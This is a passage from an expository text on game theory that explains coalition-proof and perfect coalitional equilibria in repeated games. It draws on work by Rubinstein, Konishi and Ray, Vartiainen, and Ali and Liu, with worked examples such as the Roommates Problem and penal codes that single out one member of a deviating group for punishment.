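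Such a punishment may be ruinous for the outsiders themselves, which is why Rubinstein's requirement matters. In *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980), Rubinstein showed that strong equilibria and strong perfect equilibria, which add this requirement, have the same payoffs if players care only about long-run averages and coalitions cannot randomise jointly. A punishment that lasts a thousand periods and then stops has no effect on anyone's long-run average, so the punishers do not mind carrying it out. Rubinstein also gave an example in which the two notions differ when players compare running totals, so that temporary losses count. Temporary losses also count when players discount future payoffs, so punishers then have to consider their own losses from carrying out a punishment.

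With three or more players, there may be no strong equilibrium. In the earlier game, any two players can secure 3 for one of them and 2 for the other, leaving the third with 0. If player 1 is the worst off under the plan, players 1 and 3 can agree to take 2 and 3 in every future period. Both gain, as they did in the one-shot game, because an average over periods is a mixture of the same outcomes. Player 2 can't stop them, however patient the three players are, because the pair's agreement already fixes what happens in every later period, leaving no chance to punish them.

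Strong perfect equilibrium gives deviators too much power. Xue objects that it must survive every joint deviation, including many that the deviators would not carry through. Player 1, for example, has promised to take 2 forever, although player 2 would offer a deal worth 3. A strong perfect equilibrium must also be efficient among all feasible outcomes, not just among those that an equilibrium can sustain.

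Limiting agreements to a single period also rules out some deviations that would benefit a group. The limit makes no difference for individual players, because of the one-shot deviation principle, but Xue shows that the principle fails for groups. In one of Xue's examples, players 1 and 2 get nothing in any period under the agreement. As long as player 3 keeps to it, they can change their actions so that player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 0, or the reverse. No one-period deviation makes both strictly better off, but both gain a great deal if they take turns.

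Taking turns is also a plausible agreement, because neither player is ever tempted to cheat the other. When it is player 2's turn, player 1 gets 0, but would also get 0 by going back to the original action. Under a theory that considers only one-period deviations, some plans therefore count as stable even though two players could profitably upset them by trading favours. Ali and Liu accept this limitation. In their perfect coalitional equilibrium, a coalition can make a temporary agreement to deviate, but its members cannot commit today to future agreements.

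### Tomorrow's coalitions may include outsiders

In CPNE, only a subset of the deviators can deviate again. This nestedness restriction makes some sense when deals are secret. But in a repeated game, the other players see what happened before they choose again, and they can offer one of the deviators something better.

Suppose players 1 and 3 have just deviated together in the game of pairs, getting payoffs of 2 and 3 and leaving player 2 with 0. In the next period, player 2 can offer to act with player 1, who would then get 3 instead of 2, while player 3 would get 0. Player 3 should anticipate this before joining player 1. The nestedness restriction excludes the coalition of players 1 and 2, because player 2 was not one of the original deviators. If we drop the restriction, coalitions no longer shrink from one round to the next, and we lose the induction over players as well as the induction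 over periods.

Chung tried to do without both in *Coalition-Stable Equilibria in Repeated Games*, a 2004 conference paper. The plan must ensure that no coalition wants to make a self-enforcing deviation in any subgame. A deviation is self-enforcing if no further self-enforcing deviation would upset it, so the definition refers to itself, much like Asheim's. Chung's main result is that most of this complexity is redundant, because in infinitely repeated games with discounting, a fixed set of punishment paths like Abreu's can support every equilibrium outcome. Chung also proves that an equilibrium exists and gives an iterative procedure for computing the set of equilibrium payoffs.

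These results are desirable, but they do not show that CPNE itself extends easily to repeated games. Chung's existence result covers stage games as well as repeated ones, and some three-player stage games have no CPNE. Unless the result excludes those games, Chung's notion must differ from the original even for games played once.

Chander and Wooders (2016), in *The Subgame Perfect Core*, study extensive games, in which players move in a given order. They allow coalitions to form at any point in the game, but only among players who still have decisions to make, and only to coordinate those decisions. They assume that everyone outside the coalition acts alone, citing an earlier result of Chander's that the remaining players may have good reason to stay apart in a repeated game of coalition formation. They use these assumptions to define a subgame-perfect strong Nash equilibrium, and they prove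 that it is always coalition-proof.

A perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium need not be a subgame-perfect strong equilibrium, as a small game in their paper shows. Player 1 can stop, which gives payoffs of (2, 1), with player 1's payoff listed first, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses between (4, 2) and (1, 3). Player 2 would choose (1, 3), so player 1 stops. Both players would gain by jointly deviating to (4, 2), so the game has no subgame-perfect strong equilibrium. But the deviation isn't credible, because player 2 would break the agreement once player 1 had continued, so stopping is perfectly coalition-proof.

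Restricting coalitions to players who still have decisions to make helps in games that end, because the possible coalitions become smaller as players finish their moves. In an infinitely repeated game, no player ever finishes, so every coalition remains possible in every period and its members can always coordinate all their future play. The notion then imposes essentially the same requirements as Rubinstein's strong perfect equilibrium and has the same existence problem.

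### When today's outcome limits tomorrow's choices

In a repeated game, the players choose from the same actions, with the same payoffs, in every period, so past actions affect later play only through the plan. But many arrangements last until someone changes them. A treaty remains in force until some country leaves it, and two people who share a flat go on sharing it until someone moves out. In these situations, the current arrangement determines which coalitions can change it and what they can change it to.

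Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray proposed a model of such situations in 2003, which Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, sets out in detail. There is a finite set of states. In each state x, player i gets a payoff uᵢ(x) per period, and each coalition has a list of states to which it can move. A process of coalition formation gives the probability p(x, y) of going from state x to state y in the next period. From these probabilities, each player can work out what it is worth to be in a given state:

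Vᵢ(x) = (1 − δ) uᵢ(x) + δ Σ p(x, y) Vᵢ(y), summed over all states y.

A move from x to y is profitable for a coalition if Vᵢ(y) ≥ Vᵢ(x) for every member i, and strictly profitable if Vᵢ(y) > Vᵢ(x) for every member. A process is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. First, every move that happens with positive probability must be profitable for some coalition that can make it, and that coalition must have no other move that all its members prefer. Second, if some coalition has a strictly profitable move, the state must change, and at least one such move must have positive probability.

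This takes care of the circularity, because the players judge each move by the very process that their moves create. It also places no limit on who may move next, so outsiders can join in. Konishi and Ray proved that an equilibrium always exists, but it may involve chance or go round in circles forever. Ray's example has three players and three states, with a between 0 and 1:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Who can move, and where |
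|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State x** | 1 | a | 0 | players 2 and 3, to y |
| **State y** | 0 | 1 | a | players 1 and 3, to z |
| **State z** | a | 0 | 1 | players 1 and 2, to x |

In each state, the two players who can move would both get more in the next one. Suppose they are patient, so they care only about where the process finally stops. If it stops at y, players 2 and 3 will leave x to get there. If it continues from y and stops at z, player 2 would end up with 0 instead of a, and so refuses to leave x. A state is therefore stable exactly when the next one is unstable, so stable and unstable states must alternate around the circle, which is possible with four states but not with three.

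What happens instead depends on a. If a is at most 1/(1 + δ), there is an equilibrium in which the process moves on in every period and never stops. If a is higher, no equilibrium without chance exists. In the symmetric equilibrium that Ray calculates, the process leaves each state with probability

p = (1 − a)(1 − δ) / (δ(2a − 1)).

With a = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, this is about 0.037, so each state lasts 27 periods on average. More patient players stay in each state longer, but no state becomes permanent.

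Players can also abandon a good outcome that they could have kept. In another of Ray's examples, two players start in a state that pays each of them 1, the highest payoff available. If one leaves, that player gets −1 and the other gets −5 for one period, and both get 0 from then on. There is an equilibrium in which they stay, but when δ is at least 2/3, there is also one in which they abandon the good state at once. Each is equally likely to leave first, and each would rather leave than be left behind.

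In all of these processes, what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the players reached it. Vartiainen adds memory to the three-state example by letting the players distinguish between two phases, calm and alert. In the calm phase, nobody is supposed to move, and if a pair does, the phase becomes alert. In the alert phase, the pair that can move does so once, and the phase returns to calm.

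Suppose that the players are calm at x, and players 2 and 3 consider moving to y. They would arrive there in the alert phase, so players 1 and 3 would move on to z, where the process would stop. Player 2 would get 0 instead of a, and therefore refuses. The threat is credible because moving from y to z raises player 1's payoff from 0 to a and player 3's from a to 1. Player 3 would gain from the whole sequence, going from 0 at x to 1 at z, but player 2's loss is enough to prevent it. Player 2 would be punished by player 3, the other deviator, and player 1, the former outsider.

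Vartiainen proves that every finite game of this kind has a deterministic process with memory that stops after finitely many moves from any history and leaves no coalition with a profitable one-time deviation. Players care only about the final outcome, so this version corresponds to Konishi and Ray's model with long-run averages instead of discounting. The outcome need not be efficient, but in Vartiainen's version of the prisoner's dilemma it is always mutual cooperation. The pair can move from mutual defection to cooperation, and a player who defects alone can expect the other to defect too.

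Dutta and Vartiainen (2020), in *Coalition formation and history dependence*, extend the result to a setting in which all players share one forecast. For every history, the forecast specifies which coalition will move next, if any, and which state it will choose. A coalition may not make a move if another move would leave all its members better off in the end. Dutta and Rajiv Vohra had earlier applied the same rule to forecasts that depend only on the current state. When the forecast may depend on history, stable outcomes exist in all finite games. They also exist in a large class of games in which members can divide a coalition's total payoff freely, even under a stricter version of the rule that considers other coalitions' moves.

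Memory can make many outcomes stable at once, as in the folk theorem. In the three-state example, Vartiainen's two phases work equally well from x, y or z, so the players remain wherever they start.

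## Perfect coalitional equilibrium: no group gains by deviating once

In Vartiainen's model, players sustain an outcome by remembering who deviated from it and leaving one of the deviators worse off for having done so. The same idea works in a repeated game, where today's outcome places no limit on tomorrow's choices. Ali and Liu call a plan a perfect coalitional equilibrium if, after every history, no group can make all its members better off by deviating for one period, counting the plan's response. This avoids the circularity of earlier definitions. The plan already specifies what happens after a deviation, and that response must pass the same test, so nobody has to work out which further deviations would follow.

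Ali and Liu first circulated the working paper in 2019. Ali and Liu (2020), in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, called such plans stable conventions. The June 2026 version calls them perfect coalitional equilibria (PCE).

### What each coalition can bring about

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player deviates by changing their own action. In other settings, a player may be unable to change the outcome alone. For example, two people can share a room only if both agree, and a single voter usually can't change the result of an election. To cover such cases, Ali and Liu replace action profiles with alternatives. An alternative a fully describes what happens in one period and gives each player i a payoff vᵢ(a). In every period, the plan names a default alternative, which takes effect unless a coalition blocks it. If coalition C blocks the default a, it can choose any alternative in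 a set E(C, a). C's effectivity correspondence is the rule that assigns such a set to every default.

- In a strategic game, E(C, a) contains every action profile in which the players outside C do what a prescribes. From SS in the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 alone can reach ES, and the pair can reach all four cells.
- In matching, people need each other's consent. Suppose Ann and Bella share a room and Carol lives alone. Bella by herself can only stay or leave. Carol by herself can do nothing. Together, Bella and Carol can move in with each other, which leaves Ann alone.
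- In majority voting with an odd number of voters, any majority can choose any policy, and a smaller group cannot change the default at all.

A coalition can always keep the default, and a larger coalition can do whatever a smaller one can. The sets also specify how outsiders respond within the period. In the strategic game, outsiders keep their actions fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium. A modeller who thinks outsiders would react at once has to include that reaction in the sets.

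Ali and Liu also assume that everyone sees who blocked, because the outcome may not reveal it. If Ann and Bella were due to share but all three end up living alone, either of the two may have left, and the others need to know which one to punish. This assumption is unnecessary in strategic games, where everyone can see whose action departed from the plan.

### The definition

Let σ(h) be the default that the plan σ names after history h, and let Uᵢ(h) be player i's normalised discounted payoff from following the plan from there onward. If coalition C blocks and chooses a′, the plan continues from the longer history (h, a′, C). The coalition *profitably blocks* the plan at h if there is some a′ in E(C, σ(h)) such that

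(1 − δ) vᵢ(a′) + δ Uᵢ(h, a′, C) > Uᵢ(h) for every i in C.

A plan is a PCE if no coalition profitably blocks it at any history. In other words, for every history h, every coalition C and every a′ that C could choose, at least one member i must satisfy

(1 − δ) vᵢ(a′) + δ Uᵢ(h, a′, C) ≤ Uᵢ(h).

It need not be the same member after every history, or for every deviation by the same coalition.

Every PCE of a repeated strategic game is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, because single players count as coalitions. Grim trigger shows that a subgame perfect equilibrium need not be a PCE. In its SS phase, the pair gains even by playing EE for a single period, which gives each player 2(1 − δ) instead of 0. This deviation is enough to rule out a PCE, although it is not credible in the sense of coalition-proofness, so in this respect PCE gives deviators more power.

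Ali and Liu's 2020 version describes the same condition in terms of the core. The plan fixes the continuation payoffs, so today's decision is a one-shot game in which each player's payoff is (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the continuation payoff. After every history, a PCE prescribes an alternative in the core of that game, just as a subgame perfect equilibrium prescribes one of its Nash equilibria.

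### The Roommates Problem

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the Roommates Problem in 1962. In Ali and Liu's version, Ann, Bella and Carol decide every month who lives with whom, and a room holds only two people. Each row shows what one person gets from sharing with each of the others and from living alone.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
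| **Bella** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

Everyone would rather share than live alone, but Ann likes Bella best, Bella likes Carol best, and Carol likes Ann best. If they decide only once, no arrangement is stable. When Ann and Bella share, Bella can leave to share with Carol, and both gain because Bella prefers Carol and Carol was living alone. In the same way, Carol would leave Bella for Ann, and Ann would leave Carol for Bella. If all three live alone, any two would gain by sharing.

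In the repeated game, the plan can make the person who trades up live alone afterwards. Let Ann and Bella share every month until somebody deviates, and let the plan respond to deviations as follows:

| Arrangement in force | Payoffs (Ann, Bella, Carol) | Tempted pair | If they deviate, from next month | Who is deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella share | 3, 2, 1 | Bella and Carol | Ann and Carol share | Bella |
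| Ann and Carol share | 2, 1, 3 | Ann and Bella | Bella and Carol share | Ann |
| Bella and Carol share | 1, 3, 2 | Ann and Carol | Ann and Bella share | Carol |

Each new arrangement lasts until the tempted pair in its own row deviates. The plan ignores all other deviations.

Take the first row. Bella gets 2 a month if she stays with Ann. If she moves in with Carol, she gets 3 for one month and then 1 a month for good. She stays if

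2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 1 · δ,

which holds exactly when δ ≥ 1/2. Carol would love to go ahead. She would get 2 this month and 3 from then on, instead of 1 throughout. But she can't move in with Bella unless Bella agrees. The other two rows have the same numbers with the names changed, so Ann refuses in the second and Carol in the third.

No other group gains either. In each arrangement, one person already gets 3, the most anyone can ever get, so she will not join any deviation. The other two are the tempted pair. Acting alone, the one without a roommate can change nothing, and the one with a roommate can only leave, which would lose her a month of company and gain her nothing. The plan is therefore a PCE whenever δ is at least 1/2.

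The punishments are credible because each benefits somebody who can defend it. A plan that made all three live alone for good would punish both deviators, but it could not be a PCE because any two of the three would gain by sharing for a month, since nothing worse than living alone could follow.

### What a one-period test leaves out

In Xue's example of trading favours, neither player was ever tempted to break the deal. Taking turns is harder when it requires a sacrifice. Suppose the default pays two players 1 each in every period. Neither can change it alone, but together they can switch for one period to X, which pays (3, 0), or to Y, which pays (0, 3).

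Consider the plan that prescribes the default forever, whatever has happened. If the pair switches once, one of them gets 0 today instead of 1, and the future stays the same. That player refuses, so the plan is a PCE for every δ. But suppose they alternate, starting with X. Their payoffs are then

player 1: (1 − δ)(3 + 3δ² + 3δ⁴ + …) = 3/(1 + δ),

player 2: (1 − δ)(3δ + 3δ³ + 3δ⁵ + …) = 3δ/(1 + δ).

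Player 1's payoff is always above 1, and player 2's is above 1 when δ exceeds 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the players get about 1.58 and 1.42. Strong perfect equilibrium, which lets deviators commit to a strategy for the rest of the game, therefore rules out a plan that PCE allows.

Whether this counts against PCE depends on whether the pair could keep such a deal. They could not if the deal has a fixed length. Suppose they agree on X today, Y tomorrow and the default after that. Tomorrow, player 1 will already have received 3 and would get 0 from Y. Player 1 would rather refuse and get 1. Player 2 foresees this and refuses X today. As Ali and Liu note, any profitable joint deviation of limited length either includes a profitable one-period deviation or requires some member to act against their own interest at some step.

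An open-ended deal is different because there is always another turn to look forward to. Suppose the players agree that whoever skips a turn at getting 0 still owes it. A player whose turn it is to get 0 receives V = 3δ/(1 + δ) from going along. Skipping gives 1 today and the same choice tomorrow, for a payoff of (1 − δ) + δV. Going along is at least as good exactly when V ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2. So whenever both players want the deal, neither will break it. Assuming that groups can't make binding agreements therefore doesn't rule out this deal, because the players would keep it anyway.

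Ali and Liu instead defend the concept by interpreting the players as sharing an expectation about how play will continue, which a deviating group can't coordinate to change. Player 2 turns down X because they expect the default tomorrow, not repayment. This makes sense for strangers who strike a quick bargain, but it is harder to accept for a pair who can talk at length. If they can agree on X today, they can presumably also discuss Y tomorrow.

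The better arrangement, alternating with the rule about skipped turns, can also be a PCE. This holds when δ is at least 1/2, the plan can name X and Y as defaults, and either player can restore the old default for a period. The game then has one PCE in which the players never trade favours and another in which they always do. The definition identifies expectations that no group would upset by a one-period deviation, but it doesn't imply that players will settle on the best ones.

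Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, start from the opposite assumption. In their model, a coalition of insiders negotiates the equilibrium itself and often renegotiates it, guiding outsiders with promised rewards and punishments. But outsiders have no part in the talks, so a promise to them lasts only until the next renegotiation. If the insiders renegotiate every period, they can't rely on such promises and have to pay outsiders directly.

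The one-period limit makes no difference for a group whose members all have equivalent utilities. Whatever benefits one member benefits all, so the group behaves like a single player. Ali and Liu use the reasoning of the one-shot deviation principle to show that such a group has a profitable lasting deviation only if it also has a profitable one-period deviation. The principle fails for the players who trade favours because their interests are opposed in each period.

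### When constant punishments suffice

In the Roommates plan, every punishment consists of one arrangement that stays in force until the next deviation. Ali and Liu call a plan with this property *stationary*. Ordinary repeated games often need punishments that change over time, such as the one-period fine in the earlier game with actions C, G and B. But Ali and Liu identify a class of games in which stationary plans can do everything that other plans can. These games meet two conditions:

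1. *Convexity.* Any average of the payoff vectors that alternatives give is also the payoff vector of some alternative. This holds when players divide a sum of money, or when they can use a public lottery and must decide whether to block before the draw.
2. *Default-independent power.* What a coalition can get by blocking does not depend on the default. Formally, each coalition C has a set D(C) of payoff vectors for its members. From any default a, C can obtain the vectors in D(C) and the one that a itself gives it, and nothing else.

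If both conditions hold, then for every δ, any payoffs that some PCE supports are also the payoffs of a stationary PCE.

To see why, take a PCE and a history after which the players' payoffs are y, perhaps from a complicated path. By convexity, some alternative gives exactly y in every period, so we can replace the path with that alternative forever. The players' payoffs from complying stay the same. By default-independent power, the coalitions can get nothing new by blocking. For each vector z in D(C), the original plan had a continuation, with payoffs y′, that deterred some member i:

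yᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) zᵢ + δ y′ᵢ.

The same continuation still deters that member. We can then replace this continuation, too, with a constant alternative with payoff y′, and do the same after every history.

The Roommates Problem satisfies the second condition, because Bella and Carol can get 3 and 2 by rooming together, whatever the default is. It fails the first unless the players can use lotteries, because there are only four arrangements. Strategic games generally fail the second condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, player 1 can choose between payoffs of 2 and 3 when player 2 plays E, but only between −1 and 0 when player 2 plays S.

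In an example from Ali and Liu that satisfies both, three players divide a dollar every period. Player 1 can impose any division together with either player 2 or player 3, but players 2 and 3 can do nothing without player 1. If the game is played once, only divisions that give player 1 the whole dollar are in the core. If player 2 had anything, players 1 and 3 could take it and share it.

When the game is repeated, patient players can even sustain an equal split between players 2 and 3 that leaves player 1 with nothing. If anyone blocks it, player 1 gets the whole dollar from then on. Player 1 could offer player 2 the entire dollar today, but accepting would give player 2 a payoff of 1 − δ instead of 1/2, so player 2 refuses if δ ≥ 1/2.

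For any δ of at least 1/2, a PCE can sustain a division exactly when players 1 and 2 together get at least 1 − δ, and so do players 1 and 3. If a pair got less, it could divide today's dollar so that both members gained even if they got 0 from then on, the worst possible punishment. If a pair gets at least 1 − δ, then however it divides today's dollar, at least one member's share, weighted by 1 − δ, is no more than that member gets under the plan. The plan can deter that member by giving them 0 from then on, using the equal split to punish player 1 and the core division to punish player 2 or 3. At δ = 0.9, the players can therefore sustain any division that gives neither player 2 nor player 3 more than 90 cents.

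The result about stationary plans generalises one about elections. A Condorcet winner is a policy that a majority prefers to every alternative. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Sita Slavov extended this idea to elections that repeat forever. Their *Dynamic Condorcet Winner* is a plan for policy that may depend on history. At every stage, it leads to a path that a majority prefers to whatever would follow a deviation. Ali and Liu report that this notion coincides with PCE in repeated majority voting. Bernheim and Slavov had already shown that constant policies suffice there. Ali and Liu trace this to default-independent power, which is why their result also covers matching and many other cooperative games.

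Suppose three voters get (3, 2, 1) from policy P, (1, 3, 2) from Q and (2, 1, 3) from R. Two of them prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer P to R, so there is no Condorcet winner. These are the payoffs from the Roommates Problem, and the same punishments work. If voters 2 and 3 replace P with Q, everyone expects R from the next election on, which gives voter 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Voter 2 therefore refuses when δ is at least 1/2, so P, voter 1's favourite policy, can last forever even though a majority prefers Q.

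### When no equilibrium exists

If the stage game has a core alternative, a PCE exists for every δ. The plan can prescribe that alternative after every history, so a deviation has no effect on future play and some member of each coalition has nothing to gain today. If the core is empty, the players need threats to deter deviations, and threats work only if players are patient enough. At δ = 0, a PCE can prescribe only core alternatives, so no PCE exists when the core is empty.

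The Roommates Problem shows that a little patience may not be enough. In every arrangement, some pair can gain at least 1 each this month. The worst that can happen to either of them afterwards is to get 1 a month instead of 3. Each therefore gains at least

(1 − δ) · 1 − δ · 2 = 1 − 3δ.

If δ is below 1/3, this is positive whatever the plan prescribes, so no PCE exists.

Ali and Liu show that patient players have a PCE whenever they can reach payoffs that give each of them more than a certain minimum, even if the core is empty. Some games have no such payoffs. In two-player matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the choices match and loses one if they don't. If a plan must prescribe a definite choice for each player, whoever is due to lose can switch and win instead, so either player could win a penny in every period by always choosing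 the best reply to the plan. But their payoffs under the plan add up to 0, so at least one of them gets no more than 0 and would gain by deviating. Therefore no PCE exists, however patient the players are.

The cause is predictable play, which randomising prevents. If the alternatives include lotteries over actions, both players can toss a fair coin after every history. Neither player can gain by deviating alone against an opponent who does this, and the pair can't gain together because one player's gain is the other's loss.

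## Building the plan from punishment paths that are themselves equilibria

The plan for the Roommates Problem uses only three paths, and each punishes the woman who lives alone on it. Abreu's penal codes similarly have a normal path and one punishment path per player, but they address only deviations by individual players. Ali and Liu prove that in a repeated strategic game, such a code can also support any PCE path. With ten players, a plan therefore needs at most eleven paths to deter all 1,023 possible coalitions.

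### A penal code for groups

As before, x[0] is the path for normal play and x[i] is the path for punishing player i. The theorem is as follows:

A path x[0] is the path of some PCE exactly when there are paths x[1], …, x[n] that pass this test. Take any period of any of the n + 1 paths, and any action profile a′ other than the one due. Among the players whose actions have changed, there must be at least one player j for whom

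payoff to j from staying on the path ≥ (1 − δ) vⱼ(a′) + δ Uⱼ(x[j]).

The left side counts payoffs from the period of the deviation onward. The right side is j's payoff from joining the deviation if the players then follow x[j] from its beginning. Player j is the *scapegoat*, the one member of the group whom the plan punishes as if j had deviated alone. The other members get an amnesty and receive whatever payoffs x[j] gives them, which may be high.

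If only one player deviates, that player has to be the scapegoat, and the test is the same as Abreu's. If several deviate, the choice of scapegoat may depend on exactly what they did and when. The plan might punish one member of a group for one joint deviation and a different member of the same group for another. It therefore needs a rule that picks a scapegoat for every joint deviation, in addition to the list of paths, which is enough to describe the whole plan in Abreu's case.

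A player might agree to a group deviation without changing their own action, in which case the others can't tell that this player took part. They can still deter the deviation, because the scapegoat is always someone whose action did change, and one member's refusal is enough to stop the group.

If the paths pass the test, the plan is a PCE with path x[0]. The players begin on x[0]. Whenever some of them deviate from any path, everyone moves to the beginning of x[j], where j is the scapegoat for that deviation. After any history, the players are therefore somewhere on one of the n + 1 paths. The test covers every period of every path, so whichever group deviates next, at least one of its members would not gain. The punishments are credible because x[1], …, x[n] must pass the same test as x[0].

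### A code for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning, EE gives each player 2, SS gives each player 0, and a player who shirks while the other makes an effort gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Consider these three paths:

- x[0]: EE in every period.
- x[1]: ES once, then EE in every period.
- x[2]: SE once, then EE in every period.

The punishment is a fine that lasts one period. On x[1], player 1 makes an effort while player 2 shirks, and then both cooperate again. The payoffs from the start of x[1] are

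player 1: −(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1,

player 2: 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ.

At δ = 0.9, player 1 gets 1.7 and player 2 gets 2.1. On x[2], the payoffs are the other way round.

If only one player changed action, that player is the scapegoat and receives the fine. If both did, the scapegoat is the player whom the current period favours, who is player 2 when ES is due and player 1 when SE is due. When EE is due, it can be either of them.

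The table below covers every deviation when EE or ES is due, apart from those that only swap the players' names. Deviations from SE mirror those from ES. All payoffs are the scapegoat's.

| Due | Played instead | Scapegoat | Payoff from staying | Payoff from deviating | Loss from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE | SE | player 1 | 2 | 3(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1) | (1 − δ)(3δ − 1) |
| EE | SS | player 1 | 2 | δ(3δ − 1) | (1 − δ)(2 + 3δ) |
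| ES | SS | player 1 | 3δ − 1 | δ(3δ − 1) | (1 − δ)(3δ − 1) |
| ES | EE | player 2 | 3 − δ | 2(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1) | (1 − δ)(1 + 3δ) |
| ES | SE | player 2 | 3 − δ | −(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1) | (1 − δ)(4 + 3δ) |

If δ is at least 1/3, none of the losses is negative, so the code is a PCE. The two binding cases are player 1 cheating on EE and player 1 refusing to pay the fine.

The deviation that would undo the punishment is a move from ES to EE. Player 1 would like to skip the fine, and the two players could agree to do so, but only player 2 has to change action. Player 2 gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, while collecting the fine, and so would lose by returning to EE early even if doing so had no later consequences.

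Cooperation therefore requires no more patience than it did under grim trigger, even though the plan must now also deter joint deviations by the pair. No other code could sustain cooperation with less patience, because the punishment under grim trigger already holds each player to the minmax payoff of 0.

When δ is below 1/3, the game has no PCE. A player who is supposed to play E can gain 1 today by shirking, so she plays E only if her continuation payoff is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is more than 2. The players' payoffs never add up to more than 4, so they can't both get more than 2, and EE can never occur. Without EE, their payoffs add up to at most 2. Since each gets at least 0, neither can get more than 2, so nobody ever plays E. The only remaining possibility is SS forever, which is not a PCE because the two players would deviate together to EE.

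More patient players can use longer fines. If player 1 must make the effort alone for T periods, player 1's payoff from the punishment is 3δᵀ − 1, and player 1 accepts the fine as long as this is not negative. At δ = 0.9, the fine can last up to ten periods, which lowers the payoff to about 0.046. The same choice of scapegoat still works because the player who benefits from the fine gets 3 in each of those periods.

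### Why grim trigger fails

Grim trigger is also a penal code, with SS forever as both x[1] and x[2]. It passes Abreu's test when δ is at least 1/3 but fails the test for groups. If the pair switches from SS to EE for one period, each player gains 2(1 − δ) whichever of them is the scapegoat, so neither will refuse.

The players already receive the worst payoff that any equilibrium can give them, so no change in what follows the deviation can deter them from taking 2(1 − δ) today. SS forever is therefore not a PCE path for any δ, and no PCE can use it as a punishment. The one-period fine works because it gives one of the two players something to lose.

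### Does every equilibrium have such a code?

To complete the proof of the theorem, we have to show that suitable punishment paths exist if x[0] is the path of some PCE. That PCE might respond to each deviation with a different continuation, and there may be infinitely many continuations.

For each player i, let x[i] be the PCE path that gives i the lowest payoff. Take any of the paths x[0], x[1], …, x[n] and any deviation from it. The path belongs to some PCE, in which a path y follows the deviation. Some deviator j does not gain when y follows. Every continuation of a PCE is itself a PCE, so y is a PCE path, and x[j] gives j no more than y does. Therefore j does not gain when x[j] follows either. Since the path and the deviation were arbitrary, the code passes the test.

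Replacing y with x[j] may make the other deviators much better off, but this does no harm because the group cannot act without j. The problem can't arise with Abreu's codes, where there are no other deviators.

The argument requires each player to have a worst PCE path, but an infinite set of paths may not contain one. For example, if the paths gave player 1 payoffs of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but never 0, then for every path there would be a worse one. Ali and Liu rule this out by adapting self-generation, a method that Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed around 1990.

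For any set Y of paths, let Ψ(Y) be the set of paths that players can enforce with punishments from Y. In other words, a path x belongs to Ψ(Y) if, for every deviation from x, some deviator does not gain when a suitable path in Y follows. The punishment may vary with the deviation. Start with the set X of all paths, and apply Ψ again and again:

X ⊇ Ψ(X) ⊇ Ψ(Ψ(X)) ⊇ …

In the first round, players may use any threat, credible or not. In each later round, they may use only threats that survived the previous one.

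In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst threat at the start is that a player makes the effort alone forever, for a payoff of −1. But a player can always shirk today, get at least 0, and face the threat tomorrow. Every path that survives the first round therefore gives each player at least −δ in every continuation. Each further round multiplies this bound by δ, so after k rounds it is −δᵏ. At δ = 0.9, the bound is about −0.35 after ten rounds, and it approaches the minmax payoff of 0 but never reaches it.

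SS forever survives the first round at δ = 0.9 because, under the threat of −1 forever, the scapegoat would lose more than it gained if the pair switched to EE. The threats become milder in later rounds, and by the sixteenth round at the latest, none is harsh enough to keep the pair at SS.

The paths that survive every round are exactly the PCE paths. No round can remove a PCE path, because the continuations of a PCE are themselves PCE paths and include every punishment needed to enforce it. Conversely, suppose that every path in a set Y can be enforced with punishments from Y, so that Y ⊆ Ψ(Y). Then the players can follow any path in Y and answer each deviation, including any deviation from a punishment, with the right punishment from Y. This plan is a PCE. We still have to check that the paths left after all the rounds form such a set, and that the set has a worst path for each player.

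Both facts follow from compactness. Two paths are close if they prescribe the same or nearly the same actions for a long time from the start. For example, EE for a hundred periods and SS thereafter is close to EE forever. Because of discounting, close paths have close payoffs. A set of paths is compact if every infinite sequence from it has a subsequence that converges to a path in the set. The set of all paths is compact, which is easiest to see when each player has finitely many actions. In any infinite sequence of paths, infinitely many must then begin with the same action profile. Infinitely many of those must also agree in the second period, and continuing in this way determines the limit path period by period.

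Ψ preserves compactness. Suppose that Y is compact and that a sequence of paths in Ψ(Y) converges to a path x. Given any group and any deviation, some member of the group refuses to join at each path in the sequence. The group is finite, so some member j refuses at infinitely many of these paths. Since Y is compact, the punishments that make j refuse have a subsequence that converges to a path in Y. Payoffs are continuous and weak inequalities are preserved in the limit, so j also refuses to leave x. This holds for every group and deviation, so x is in Ψ(Y).

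A similar argument applies to the paths that survive every round. For each k, such a path has threats that survived k rounds. Again, some member of the group must refuse for infinitely many k, and the threats against that member have a limit that survives every round. The surviving paths can therefore enforce one another, so they are all PCE paths. The set of PCE paths is compact and payoffs are continuous, so if the set isn't empty, each player has a worst PCE path, which completes the proof.

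### Greenberg's standards of behaviour

Greenberg reached the same set of paths without describing a full plan. *The Theory of Social Situations* (Greenberg, 1991) proposes describing any social environment as a "situation", which specifies the players' current alternatives and the later positions their choices can bring about. *An application of the theory of social situations to repeated games* (1989) treats each history of a repeated game as such a position. A *standard of behaviour* σ assigns to every history h a set σ(h) of paths that are acceptable from h onward, but does not specify which of them the players will follow.

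A deviating group therefore does not know exactly what will come next. Greenberg assumes that it is cautious, or in the term used in this literature, conservative. Suppose a group C deviates from a path x by moving to a′, which leads to history h′. The group *dominates* x if σ(h′) contains at least one path and

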